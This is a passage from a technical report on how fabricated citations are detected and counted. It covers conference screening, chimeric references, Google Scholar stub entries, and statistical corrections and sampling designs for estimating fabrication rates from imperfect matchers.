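Without manual checks, many authors would have been wrongly accused. ICLR submissions had about 36 references each. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of real references and its errors are independent, about 30% of papers that length with only real references will get at least one wrong flag. At a conference of ICLR's size, that is nearly 6,000 papers. If the company's and the chairs' figures describe the same stage of screening, the actual flags were more concentrated, at about nine per flagged manuscript. Papers with many invented references would produce that pattern,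 but so would badly parsed bibliographies or papers on poorly indexed subjects.

The language-processing conference ACL screened papers after accepting them. During its final checks for 2026, it found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 papers and rejected those papers, although some authors may already have booked travel. An automated system flagged the references, and senior members of the programme committee then confirmed that they did not exist. In its statement, ACL doesn't report how many flags the committee members dismissed or mention any appeals. It adds in an update only that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

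Security conferences have published smaller but clearer counts. Stringhini and Blackburn used Hallucinator as programme chairs and checked every flag on Google Scholar. They rejected 8 of 408 submissions to ACSAC 2025, each of which had more than one fabricated reference, and found fabricated references in 11 of 298 submissions to one cycle of ICWSM 2026, a social computing conference. One invented ICWSM reference named another programme chair as its author, and that chair had to check their own publication list to be sure they hadn't written it. Stringhini and Blackburn also report that USENIX Security rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions in its first cycle for 2026. Wrong flags should have little effect on these counts because they include only confirmed cases, but the chairs would have missed any fabricated reference the software accepted.

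Under the main-track handbook of NeurIPS (2026), hallucinated citations violate the conference's code of conduct, and authors are responsible for checking what their tools produce. NeurIPS has published less about how it enforces this rule. In its position-paper track, NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, after screening with software from Pangram. That software estimates whether a model wrote the text and doesn't check whether references exist, so the 18.4% doesn't measure fabricated citations.

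EMNLP, another language-processing conference, has announced the strictest penalty. According to GPTZero, its software will check every bibliography entry in every 2026 submission, and senior committee members will verify the flags. The conference may desk-reject a paper with any "unverifiable" reference and bar all the paper's authors from submitting in 2026 and 2027. A real thesis that no database lists could count as unverifiable, and the submitters might need to supply a copy or a library record to avoid the penalty.

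## How can a fabricated item pass as real?

Evaluators usually recheck the references that a program flags but seldom the ones it accepts, so they tend to miss cases where the program has matched a fabricated reference to a real record. Chimeric references cause some of these false matches because they contain parts of real references and so agree with some record on at least one detail.

### Chimeric references and the checks they pass

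Nine of the 13 fabricated references in İlter's corrected audit are chimeric. One cites a paper called REPE, on "Multilingual Intent Detection and Slot Filling", by Zhang, Chen and Zhao at the EMNLP 2024 conference. REPE is a real method, but Zhu, Cheng, Chen and three others published it at ACL 2024, under a title that begins "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners". The reference's DOI has the right prefix for the cited venue, but it isn't the real paper's DOI.

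Another reference lists ContrastiveMix as a long paper on spoken language by Lin, Chen and Liu at NAACL 2024. The real ContrastiveMix is a short paper on information retrieval by Do, Lee and Hwang at the same conference. A third reference lists "Large Language Models Have General Value-Based Biases" as a paper in *Patterns* by Schramowski, Ceyda Turan and Nora Andersen. It resembles a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* whose first three authors are Schramowski, Cigdem Turan and Nico Andersen. All three surnames match, and a list that gives only initials would show "C. Turan" and "N. Andersen" for both papers.

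Two chimeric references carry the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distort. One, the reference to Self-Refine "with GPT-4", lists invented authors. The other cites CodeMixBench, a preprint by Sheokand and Sawant, but adds two co-authors, alters the title and gives a conference as the venue.

| Reference | A check it passes | A check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| REPE | the DOI has the right prefix for the venue; one surname (Chen) matches | comparing all the authors, or the venue |
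| ContrastiveMix | the conference and year match | comparing the authors |
| Schramowski | the surnames match | comparing the title or journal |
| CodeMixBench | the identifier leads to the real preprint; both real authors are listed | comparing the whole author list |
| Self-Refine | the identifier leads to the real paper; most of the title matches | comparing the authors |

A title check could accept or reject the Self-Refine citation, depending on its similarity formula. The published title, "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback", has 52 characters. If the extra words come at the end, the cited title has 63, and the usual formula gives a similarity of 1 − 11/63, or 0.83. That is below CiteVerifier's threshold of 0.9, so CiteVerifier would reject the citation.

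*Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, describes a program that would also accept this title. The program retrieves the 20 most similar records and accepts a title that meets any one of three conditions. The first allows up to three edits. The second requires only that the longer title begin or end with the shorter one, if the shorter has at least ten letters or digits. The third divides the number of inserted and deleted characters by the combined length of both titles and accepts a result of up to 0.1. This title meets the second and third conditions, with a result of 11/115, or 0.096, on the third.

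The second condition matches real works that were cited without their subtitles, but it can also match invented works to real ones with short titles. For example, an invented paper called "Deep learning for" some new purpose would pass if the 20 records included one titled just "Deep Learning".

### Why comparing authors found only two of the nine

İlter's program first sorted references by identifier and title alone. It classed eight of the 13 fabrications as partial matches, with a title similarity between 50% and 85%, and the other five as not found or as having another work's identifier. Accepting every partial match as real would have missed those eight, but 277 references were partial matches, so rejecting them all would have put the flagged share at 3.6%, about 25 times the rate İlter finally reported.

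A second search for the doubtful references compared the first three authors of the closest record with the cited authors. İlter then judged all 326 by hand.

| Result of the second pass | References | Chimeric | Likely fabricated | Share fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar title, different authors | 67 | 2 | 2 | 6% |
| Not found | 138 | 5 | 2 | 5% |
| Same authors, different title | 57 | 2 | 0 | 4% |
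| Not checked | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Title and authors agree | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Only two of the nine chimeric references fell into the group where they were expected, the one for similar titles and different authors. Most of the 67 references in that group were real. Comparing authors helps only after the search has found the real work, and five chimeric references had titles so altered that the search no longer found it.

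Repeated names within a reference list gave a better clue. In one survey, the two co-authors added to the CodeMixBench reference also appear on a translation paper that İlter could not trace. Another survey credits two real systems to "Smith, George; Huang, Lisa" and "Johnson, Peter; Davis, Emily". These two surveys contain 11 of the 13 fabrications, so finding one fabricated reference is a good reason to check the rest of the list closely.

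İlter's first pass verified 8,645 references without comparing authors, so it would have accepted a real title with invented authors and never sent it to the second pass. Such references were the most common kind among the hallucinated citations that Tong and colleagues traced to a real work. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) asked models for references on 50 computer science topics, about 12,000 per model, and found that authors were the least accurate field for every model. İlter's corrected rate of 0.14% may therefore be too low.

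### Entries that exist only because someone cited them

Some registries list works without having found a document for them. Google Scholar extracts the references from the papers it indexes and tries to link each one to a document. If it finds no document, it may create an entry from the reference alone. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* describes these entries as stubs, which have no abstract but still accumulate citations. Many stand for real works that Google Scholar hasn't indexed, such as print-only publications or Tay's own blog posts, but others stand for works that never existed. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't appear to create such entries.

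Google Scholar can also link a distorted reference to a real work. Naddaf and Quill report that Google Scholar notified Cabanac that a dental journal had cited one of his publications, which is how he learned of the garbled citation of his preprint. An evaluator who trusted that link would have counted the reference as real.

Zhao and colleagues measured how often references match no paper record but already appear in Google Scholar, either as a citation-only entry or as a title in another paper. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they studied, which range from physics preprints to biomedical journals. Google Scholar can create an entry from the same article that contains the invented reference, so the rise doesn't prove that authors copy invented references from one another.

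To avoid being misled by such entries, Zhao and colleagues require at least three mentions. They accept a reference if its citation-only entry has at least three citations, or if at least three records contain its exact title. A fabricated reference therefore still passes once three papers cite it.

They also tried other thresholds and found the same rise in hallucinated citations. But the three alternatives they plot are all looser than the main rule, because they accept two citations instead of three, a larger difference between titles, or both, so the comparison can't show how many fabrications the main rule misses. If the number of fabrications that reach three mentions grows each year, the rule will miss more of them in recent papers, and the measured growth will be lower than the real growth.

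A USENIX Security 2024 paper cites "Detail enhancement analysis based hardware Trojan detection using thermal maps", by Zhao and others, in *Computer Applications in Engineering Education*, 2018. Xu and colleagues found the cited paper only in Google Scholar's citation records, where the same group of researchers cites it repeatedly. The journal's archive has no such paper, and the volume and page numbers don't match that year. Xu and colleagues suspect that the group may be citing an internal or restricted paper, but still class it as a ghost citation. It has three citations, so it would count as real under Zhao and colleagues' rule. One of these classifications must be wrong, but the citation records aren't enough to tell which.

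### One phantom reference, many papers

Counting mentions is a reliable check that a work exists only if separate authors don't cite the same non-existent work. Tay examined a phantom reference that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. It was credited to Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, education researchers who have written together on related subjects. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, which would point to human error as the origin. However, Tay warns that these papers come from very poor sources and that even their dates may be wrong. Williamson has also tracked the citations of an article he never wrote, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026).

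Spennemann (2026) studied whether models repeatedly produce such references, using "Education Governance and Datafication", a non-existent work credited to the same pair. The editors' summary in Digital Humanities Now, *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, reports the argument that such citations recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. Web search makes them rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

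Tay puts more weight on copying. Authors find the entry in Google Scholar or in another paper's reference list, and models with web search find pages that cite it. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the phantom work, it answered that the work existed and pointed to a page from a journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the work as fake, but its answers varied with the wording of the question. Tay doubts that models learn particular phantom references from training data, where these would be very rare, but nobody seems to have tested this.

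References are easy to copy without checking. In Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers, 72.6% took their reference details mainly from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting entries without checking them. The most repeated faulty citation in their audit gives the wrong title for a real paper, AugMix. İlter considers it an open question whether later papers copy chimeric references, and suggests tracing them by their unusual combinations of title, authors and identifier.

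Models also repeat citations they have fabricated. Xu and colleagues sent each model the same request several times and computed a stability score, which is one minus the ratio of distinct titles to citations. For invalid citations, the average score ranged from 0.007 for Phi-4 to 0.226 for DeepSeek. A score of 0.226 means 100 invalid citations contain about 77 different titles.

The four models with the lowest rates of invalid citations (DeepSeek, GLM-4.5, Claude 4 and Qwen-3) had the four highest scores, all above 0.17, while the other nine scored below 0.1. Better models may fabricate citations more predictably. Alternatively, more of their invalid citations may refer to real papers whose titles they get wrong in the same way each time.

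A test that accepts any item with at least three mentions can pass a fabricated one, even if a model repeats it only occasionally. If a model gives the same invented title in one of every 100 answers on a topic, and 500 authors each use one answer in a paper without checking it, about five papers will cite the title even though no author copied it from another.

Agreement between models is better evidence that a work is real than repetition by one model, but it isn't proof. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models, found that 95.6% of works named by at least three models were real, compared with 88.9% of works repeated by one model. Some of the rest may be real but missing from the audit's databases.

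### More searching, more false links

Searching more databases reduces missed links, but it also gives each invented item more chances to resemble something. Suppose each database contains 80% of real works and wrongly matches 3% of invented ones. If the databases succeed and fail independently of one another, a search of n databases has a missed-link rate a and a false-link rate b of

a = 0.2ⁿ and b = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

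The last two columns of the table give the number of flags in two collections. One has 100,000 references from published papers, 100 of them fabricated, and the other has 1,000 references from a model, 500 of them fabricated.

| Databases | Missed-link rate | False-link rate | Flags, published papers (100 fabricated) | Flags, model's references (500 fabricated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3% | 20,077 | 585 |
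| 2 | 4% | 5.9% | 4,090 | 490 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.7% | 890 | 460 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 11.5% | 248 | 443 |

Each extra database searched brings the fabrication count for published papers much closer to the truth, even though about three more fabrications go undetected. The count for the model's references is most accurate with two databases and gets worse with further searching. A procedure designed for published papers can therefore understate fabrication in a test of a model.

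The independence assumption exaggerates both effects. Regional journals missing from one database are often missing from the others, so adding databases reduces missed links less than the formula suggests. It also adds fewer false links, because an invented title that resembles a real paper will often match that same paper in both Crossref and OpenAlex.

The risk of a false link also varies by database. Google Scholar and the open web include citation-only entries and pages that merely mention a work, so adding them may sharply raise the false-link rate. Looser title thresholds have a similar effect within each database, because more of the retrieved records can pass. The choice of author names may add to the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that identifiable researchers named in hallucinated citations have on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real citations.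 A search by author will then return more papers that an invented title might resemble.

### What stricter matching costs

The most direct remedy for citation-only entries is to require evidence of the work itself, such as its full text, its publisher's page or its place in a journal's table of contents. The 43 citations of the Williamson and Piattoeva phantom would then not count as evidence that it exists. This rule also causes more missed links, because print-only books and articles in poorly indexed journals often leave no trace online except citations. İlter found 19 real works that none of the automatically searched indexes contained. An evaluator can reduce this problem by reporting "mentioned but not found" as a separate result, which someone then has to investigate by hand.

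Comparing title, authors, venue and identifier together exposes all five chimeric references in the first table, if the search finds the real paper. It also produces false alarms when a record is incomplete or describes another version of the work. Tong and colleagues point out that a false citation can match a record that lacks the field the citation gets wrong. Their program therefore treats a missing field as no evidence either way, and it searches again with different details if the first search seems to have gone wrong because of an incorrect field. This takes more queries, and people must still decide, in cases like Self-Refine, how much alteration makes a reference fabricated rather than careless. İlter counted a reference to a paper by Cao, with "More Trustworthy" inserted into the title, as a real work with altered details.

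Evaluators can also check references against a copy of the registry made before the model or author wrote them. Such a copy can't contain entries that came from those references or from later copies of them. It can still contain older entries for works that don't exist, and only a copy from before late 2022 would exclude nearly all of those that chatbots produced. Databases such as DBLP allow downloads, but Xu and colleagues had to query Google Scholar through outside services, as did Zhao and colleagues. For Google Scholar, an evaluator could instead ignore mentions in papers published after a cut-off date.

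An older copy of a registry also lacks recent real works, and models' invented references tend to carry recent dates. In Xu and colleagues' test, the share of invalid citations rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. A registry copy from 2022 would contain no papers published in 2025, so checking against it would flag the few real citations from that year along with the invented ones.

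## How can the true count be estimated from an imperfect matcher?

An evaluator who knows a matcher's error rates can work backwards from the flagged share to the true one. Solving q = f(1 − b) + (1 − f)a for f gives

f = (q − a) / (1 − a − b)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the share of items the matcher would flag even if every item were real. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the rest to account for both false flags and missed fabrications.

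The matcher from the first section misses 1% of real items and falsely links 30% of fabricated ones. It flagged 35.5% of a weak model's references, and the correction gives (0.355 − 0.01)/0.69 = 50%, the true share. The correction also recovers the true 0.1% from the 1.07% flagged in published papers, but only if the evaluator knows *a*, the share of real items missed, almost exactly.

| Assumed a | Corrected share, published papers (true share 0.1%) | Corrected share, model's references (true share 50%) |
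|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.25% | 50.1% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% | 50.0% |
| 1.1% | −0.04% | 49.9% |

To estimate *a* to within 0.05 percentage points, the evaluator would have to run the matcher on about 150,000 real references. Even then, the corrected share for the published papers could be from 0.03% to 0.17%. For the model's references, *b* matters more. If the evaluator assumes that *b* is 25% instead of 30%, the corrected share is 46.6%, and if the evaluator assumes 35%, it is 53.9%.

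Negative estimates also occur in practice. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and checked whether each item was in the relevant catalogue. The models rarely invented films, so the hand-labelled sample contained only three recommendations from outside the film catalogue. After the correction, the estimated rate of invented films was negative for three of the four models. For toys, where about half the recommendations were not in the catalogue, the correction changed the range of rates across models only from 49.3–61.0% to 44.4–65.4%.

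Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of how often a paper's reviewers raise similar points. In a fabrication count, such a zero means only that the matcher flagged no more items than its false alarms would explain. Averaging these zeros with positive estimates from other collections makes the average too high.

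A matcher that flags very little can understate the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a model judge that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect in automated customer transactions. If a judge catches 20% of defects and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% implies a true rate of 50%. In one case the judge reported no defects, which puts no useful limit on the true rate.

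### Error rates from other material

The correction requires a and b for the collection under study, but evaluators often measure them on a different one. Xu and colleagues checked samples of CiteVerifier's verdicts on citations that models had written. Eight of the 400 flags they checked were wrong: four on sources that weren't papers, three on poorly indexed works and one on a work from another field. At that rate, about 3,300 of all 166,876 flags were wrong. The collection had some 168,000 real citations, so a was about 2%.

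CiteVerifier flagged 0.115% of citations in published papers. Using the 2% false-flag rate from the models' lists would give a corrected share of about −1.9%. The hand review of published papers found 1,791 wrong flags among 2.2 million citations, a false-flag rate (*a*) of 0.08%. This rate is lower partly because the researchers had filtered out scanning errors before counting the flags.

Correcting two models' results with the same matcher error rates can rank the models in the wrong order. Suppose 30% of model A's references are fabricated and 35% of model B's. A invents whole papers, and the matcher falsely links 5% of these to real ones. B alters the details of real papers, and the matcher falsely links 40% of its fabrications. If the matcher also wrongly flags 1% of each model's real references, it flags 29.2% of A's references and 21.7% of B's in total. Correcting both figures with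 A's error rates gives estimates of 30% for A and 22% for B, although B fabricates more.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. Judges graded two models' answers to exam questions, and in one of two subjects the shared correction gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. The size of such errors depends on the correction's denominator, 1 − a − b, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. An error in a or b grows in proportion to 1/J, so an error of one percentage point becomes about 11 points when J is 0.09.

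Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before comparing them, but this requires many of the labels that a shared correction would avoid. The judge must also flag fabricated items more often than real ones, a condition stated in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). On average, the thirteen models that Xu and colleagues tried as judges flagged real items more often than fabricated ones.

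The same study of boundedly bad judges proposes a maximum-likelihood method for when the evaluator knows the error rates only within limits. The limits alone also give a range for the true share. If a is between 0 and 1% and b is between 20% and 40%, a flagged share of 1.07% implies a true share between 0.09% and 1.8%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to model judges and adds a confidence interval and a rule for dividing the hand-labelled items between the two classes. The best division depends heavily on f. With the matcher above, the best ratio for published papers is about 200 real references for every fabricated one, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from a. For the weak model's references, it is almost five fabricated ones for every real one.

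### What a review of the flags can show

For published papers, Xu and colleagues didn't need the correction because they checked every flag. Of the 2,530 flagged citations, 739 were invalid, 1,301 were valid and 490 were non-academic sources, so the flags had a precision of 29%. However, reviewing flags can't measure recall, because any invalid citations the program missed are among those it accepted.

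Their sample of 400 accepted citations can be used to estimate recall, but it is too small to do so precisely. When a random sample of n items contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. At that limit, the program would have missed about 16,000 citations, the figure given earlier, so its recall could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. A single error in the sample would have represented about 5,500 missed citations, seven times the number that the review confirmed.

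Xu and colleagues say their sample has a 5% margin of error. That margin comes from the usual formula for a share near one half, and 5% of 2.2 million citations is 110,000. To show that the program missed fewer invalid citations than it caught, they would have had to check about 8,900 accepted citations and find no errors.

Samples of the same size were ample for the models' lists, where they gave an estimate of about 48% to 50% for the true share of invalid citations. The program accepted far fewer citations there, 165,000, and the roughly 1,200 invalid ones it might have missed are few compared with the more than 160,000 it flagged correctly.

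Reviewers also need a way to find records that the matcher missed. In Ravikumar's first round of labelling, the annotator chose among entries retrieved by the matcher being tested, so the annotator couldn't see the right entry if the matcher had missed it. As a result, the matcher appeared to find every real item in the catalogue where it actually made the most errors. Ravikumar discarded those labels and built a separate search that also looked for rare words in the titles.

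Seeing the matcher's answer can also influence the reviewer. Ravikumar's labelling form showed the model judge's answer. A second pass over 59 items with the answer hidden gave the same label for 95%, but some of the candidates had also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the answer.

### Sampling by similarity score

An evaluator can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by dividing the items into groups, or strata, and sampling each one separately. Statistics Canada does this when its staff review record linkages. According to *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024), the agency usually groups pairs of records by linkage weight and may have two or more clerks review the same pair.

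Suppose a model writes 500 lists of 20 references each, and a matcher gives each of the 10,000 references a similarity score. The evaluator checks 500 of the references by hand.

| Best similarity score | References | Checked | Fabricated among those checked | Estimated fabricated in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.7 | 2,000 | 100 | 95 (95%) | 1,900 |
| 0.7 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 200 | 80 (40%) | 400 |
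| above 0.95 | 7,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 140 |
| all | 10,000 | 500 | 179 | 2,440 |

The estimated share of fabricated references is 24.4%. The raw share in the sample is 36% (179 out of 500), which is far too high because the evaluator deliberately checked more of the doubtful references. A plain threshold would have flagged 20% of the references at 0.7 and 30% at 0.95.

For the confidence interval, let W be a stratum's share of all references, p the fabricated share found in it and n the number checked. The variance of the estimate is the sum of W²p(1 − p)/n over the strata:

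0.2² × 0.0475/100 + 0.1² × 0.24/200 + 0.7² × 0.0196/200 = 0.000079

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.0089. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of ±1.7 percentage points and a 95% interval from 22.7% to 26.1%. A simple random sample of 500 would have a margin of ±3.8 points, and it would need more than 2,300 checks to match the margin of the stratified design.

More than half of the variance comes from the top stratum, although only 2% of its references are fabricated. Each fabrication found there represents 35 references, so finding five instead of four would raise the estimate by 0.35 points. A score based only on titles puts references with real titles but invented authors in this stratum. The evaluator could separate many of them by also grouping references by how well their authors match.

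### Fabrications that cluster in lists

The margin of ±1.7 points applies to these 10,000 references. The model's fabrication rate on similar requests is less certain, because the 500 lists are a sample and fabrications cluster within lists. A model may be more accurate on some topics than others, so one list may be all real and another mostly invented.

Statisticians measure clustering with the intraclass correlation ρ. It is 0 if two references from one list are no more alike than two from different lists, and 1 if the references in each list are all real or all fabricated. For lists of m items, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 6.7.

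If the 10,000 references were independent, they would contribute 0.244 × 0.756/10,000, or 0.000018, to the variance of the estimate. Clustering raises this to 0.000124. The hand checks add 0.000079, for a total of 0.000203, so the margin is ±2.8 points and the interval runs from 21.6% to 27.2%. Ignoring the clustering would reduce the margin to ±1.9 points.

Clustering widens the margin of error much more when the evaluator checks whole lists. Checking 25 complete lists also takes 500 checks, but the margin is about ±10 points. Checking a few references from each of many lists is therefore better, unless opening each new list takes a lot of time.

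Xu and colleagues report margins for their thirteen models that fit the most cautious assumption, ρ = 1. DeepSeek's rate, for example, is 14.23% ± 1.65 points, which is the margin obtained by treating each of its roughly 1,710 readable lists as one observation. Treating its 27,973 citations as independent would give ±0.41 points.

An evaluator who doesn't know ρ can use a cluster bootstrap. The study of AI reviewers drew 82 papers at random, with replacement, from its set of 82 and recalculated the result from all the pairs of reviews for the papers drawn. It also redrew the judge's error rates each time to reflect their uncertainty. It repeated this 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For reference lists, the evaluator would redraw whole lists.

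### Importance sampling

Importance sampling extends stratified sampling by giving each item its own chance of selection. An item that is ten times as likely to be selected as in a simple random sample counts for one tenth as much in the estimate. This weighting corrects the bias from uneven selection, so the evaluator can sample informative items more often.

*In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) presents a version that adjusts these chances as labels come in. The algorithm, OASIS, first groups pairs of records by similarity score and initially guesses the share of matches in each group. It then picks a pair for a person to label, updates the guess for that group and recalculates which pairs would be most useful to label next. On data with about 3,000 non-matching pairs for every match, it needed up to 83% fewer labels than other sampling methods for equally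 accurate results.

OASIS estimates precision, recall and F-measure (a weighted version of F1) for pairs of records, so counting fabricated items requires different selection chances. A simple weighted count has the lowest variance when each item's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of its probability of being fabricated. An item with a one in 10,000 probability of being fabricated should then be checked about a hundredth as often as one that is almost certainly fabricated.

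These probabilities are guesses, and a wrong guess can distort the estimate. If the evaluator never checks exact title matches because they seem safe, the estimate will omit every fabrication among them, however many other items the evaluator checks. Marchant and Rubinstein prevent this by selecting some pairs at random, so that every pair has some chance of being chosen. However, a fabrication found in a pair that had only a small chance of being chosen receives a very large weight, which can make the estimate jump.

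### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines the matcher's verdicts on all items with a random sample that a person has checked. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the basic estimate. In the terms used here, it is

estimated f = flagged share of all items − (flagged share of the sample − fabricated share of the sample)

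The term in brackets is the matcher's net error in the sample. Suppose the matcher flags 30% of the same 10,000 references, and the evaluator checks 500 chosen completely at random. The matcher flagged 155 of these 500 (31%). The evaluator finds that 36 of those flags are wrong and that the matcher missed eight fabrications, so 127 of the 500 references (25.4%) are fabricated. The estimate for all 10,000 is therefore 30 − (31 − 25.4) = 24.4%.

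The hand-checked sample alone would give an estimate of 25.4%, with a margin of ±3.8 points. By chance, the sample contains slightly too many flagged references, which the matcher's verdicts on the full collection correct for. Combining the sample with those verdicts reduces the margin to ±2.6 points, because that margin depends only on the 44 references where the matcher and the person disagree.

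A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a factor λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the matcher's verdicts, and setting it to 1 gives the basic estimate. The best value here is about 0.74, which gives an estimate of 24.7% ± 2.3 points. The stratified design is still more precise, at ±1.7 points, because more of its checks go to doubtful references.

Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples the basic estimate is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The basic estimate also avoids dividing by J, so a weak matcher makes it less useful but not unstable. However, the checked sample must come from the collection under study, so the evaluator needs new labels for each model.

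Prediction-powered inference is still imprecise when fabrications are rare. In the collection of 100,000 published references with 100 fabrications, a random sample of 500 would probably contain about five wrong flags and no fabrications. The basic estimate would have a margin of about ±0.9 percentage points, nine times the true share, and could easily be negative.

Checking every flagged reference works better there. The matcher flags 1,069 references, and checking them all would find 70 fabrications and remove the uncertainty about a. If the evaluator then checked 3,000 accepted references and found no fabrications, at most about 99 could remain, so the true share would lie between 0.07% and 0.17%. This takes about 4,100 checks, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction needed about 150,000 real references for a wider interval.

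### Choosing a matcher for counting

Ravikumar used 201 hand-labelled items to test six ways of deciding whether a recommended item was in a catalogue. In this table, net bias is the share of items that a method places in the catalogue minus the share that the annotator places there, in percentage points. Methods with a positive bias undercount fabrications, and those with a negative bias overcount them.

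| Method | F1 | Net bias, all items | Net bias, toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say that every item is in the catalogue | 0.782 | +35.8 | +52.6 |
| Exact match after removing accents | 0.656 | −31.3 | −42.3 |
| Token-set similarity of at least 90 | 0.857 | +14.4 | +28.2 |
| Token-sort similarity of at least 90 | 0.755 | −22.9 | −37.2 |
| Rules for the form of titles | 0.785 | −21.9 | −37.2 |
| Language model as judge | 0.904 | −4.0 | −1.3 |

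Labelling every item as real earns a higher F1 than two of the actual methods, even though it gives a fabrication rate of zero. The token-set rule, a common choice, gives a perfect score when one title contains all the words of the other, so a short catalogue entry can match many longer invented titles. Applied to the whole toy catalogue, the rule matched 93.8% of the labelled toys to an entry, while the annotator matched 48.9%.

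Ravikumar chose the language model for its low net bias, which is a sensible criterion for a count. But the model's errors partly cancel, because it wrongly accepted eight items and wrongly rejected 16. As with any matcher, that balance would shift in a collection with a different share of fabricated items. For local businesses, the token-set rule had a smaller bias than the language model, at +5.0 points against −7.5.

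### Estimating linkage errors without checking every pair

Record linkage has its own methods for estimating errors. Belin and Rubin (1995), in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage*, estimate what share of links would be false at each threshold. They treat the weights of all candidate pairs as a mixture of two overlapping curves, one for true matches and one for non-matches. They then calculate the share of false links at a threshold from how much of each curve lies above it. The method avoids the assumption that fields agree independently, which distorts error rates derived from the m- and u-probabilities.

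Fitting the curves requires pairs whose true status is known, as Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014) explain in *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, which applies the method to US Census Bureau data. The method also works poorly if the curves overlap heavily or one group has several peaks, according to Haque and Mengersen (2020) in *Assessing the accuracy of individual link with varying block sizes*. In *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates*, Winkler offers a version that needs no labelled pairs when most true matches are well separated from other pairs, but considers the general problem probably impossible to solve without them.

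Fabricated references are likely to produce an extra peak. Unrelated pairs have low weights and true matches have high ones, while a chimeric reference paired with the paper it imitates has a weight in between. Two curves would have to fit all three groups, so the estimated false-match rate could be badly wrong. The method would transfer better if the evaluator fitted it to labelled pairs that included chimeric references.

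*False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and van de Wiel, 2025) describes a newer approach, which adds artificial records to the larger file. These records resemble the real ones and increase the file's size by 10%. Any link to an artificial record must be false. If a program makes 700 links to real records and five to artificial ones, about 50 of the 700 should be false, because there are ten times as many real records. The estimated share of false links is 50/700, or about 7%.

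On survey data with known identities, this estimate was off by an average of about 15% of the true value. Estimates based on the linkage programs' own probabilities were off by 20% to 200%. The method works with any linkage program but doesn't estimate missed links, which depend on what errors real records contain.

Decoys in a registry would show how often references link to unrelated records by chance. They wouldn't reproduce the resemblance between a fabricated reference and the particular paper it imitates, so the method would tend to underestimate false links caused by that resemblance. It would also count real references linked to the wrong record, which don't affect a fabrication count. Planting known fabrications among the references makes more sense for counting how many references exist. If the matcher links 12 of 100 planted fabrications, b is about 12%, provided that the planted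 fabrications resemble those the model produces.

In *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024) estimate errors from the number of links each record receives. In the simplest case, one file is a complete register of the population, so every record in the other file has exactly one true partner. A record with no links is therefore missing its true link, and a record with three links has at least two false ones. They model the number of links as one true link, present with probability p, plus a random number of false links with average λ.

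This reasoning fails when items may be fabricated, because an item with no link may have no record in the registry. Suppose a share c of the items have a record, and the matcher finds an existing record with probability p. An item then has a correct link with probability cp, and we can estimate only this product from the numbers of links. If cp is 0.7, perhaps 70% of the items have records and the matcher finds them all, or perhaps 87.5% have records and it finds 80% of them.

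Dasylva and colleagues extend the model to two incomplete files. They deal with this ambiguity by using a linkage with very high recall, or by making assumptions about how errors in a matching pair's fields are related. With p close to 1, the evaluator could estimate c and so the share of items without a record, which includes real works missing from the registry. But the model assumes that neither file contains records from outside the population, and fabricated items are outside it. The model also excludes matchers that keep only the best candidate, which rules out many citation checkers.

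### Why small test sets flatter a matcher

In *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, Binette, York and colleagues (2023) studied PatentsView, a website that groups US patents by inventor. In one experiment, they evaluated a grouping in which 52% of the links were correct. They sampled some inventors, kept only those inventors' records and calculated precision in the usual way. The calculated precision was usually close to 100% and never below 80%.

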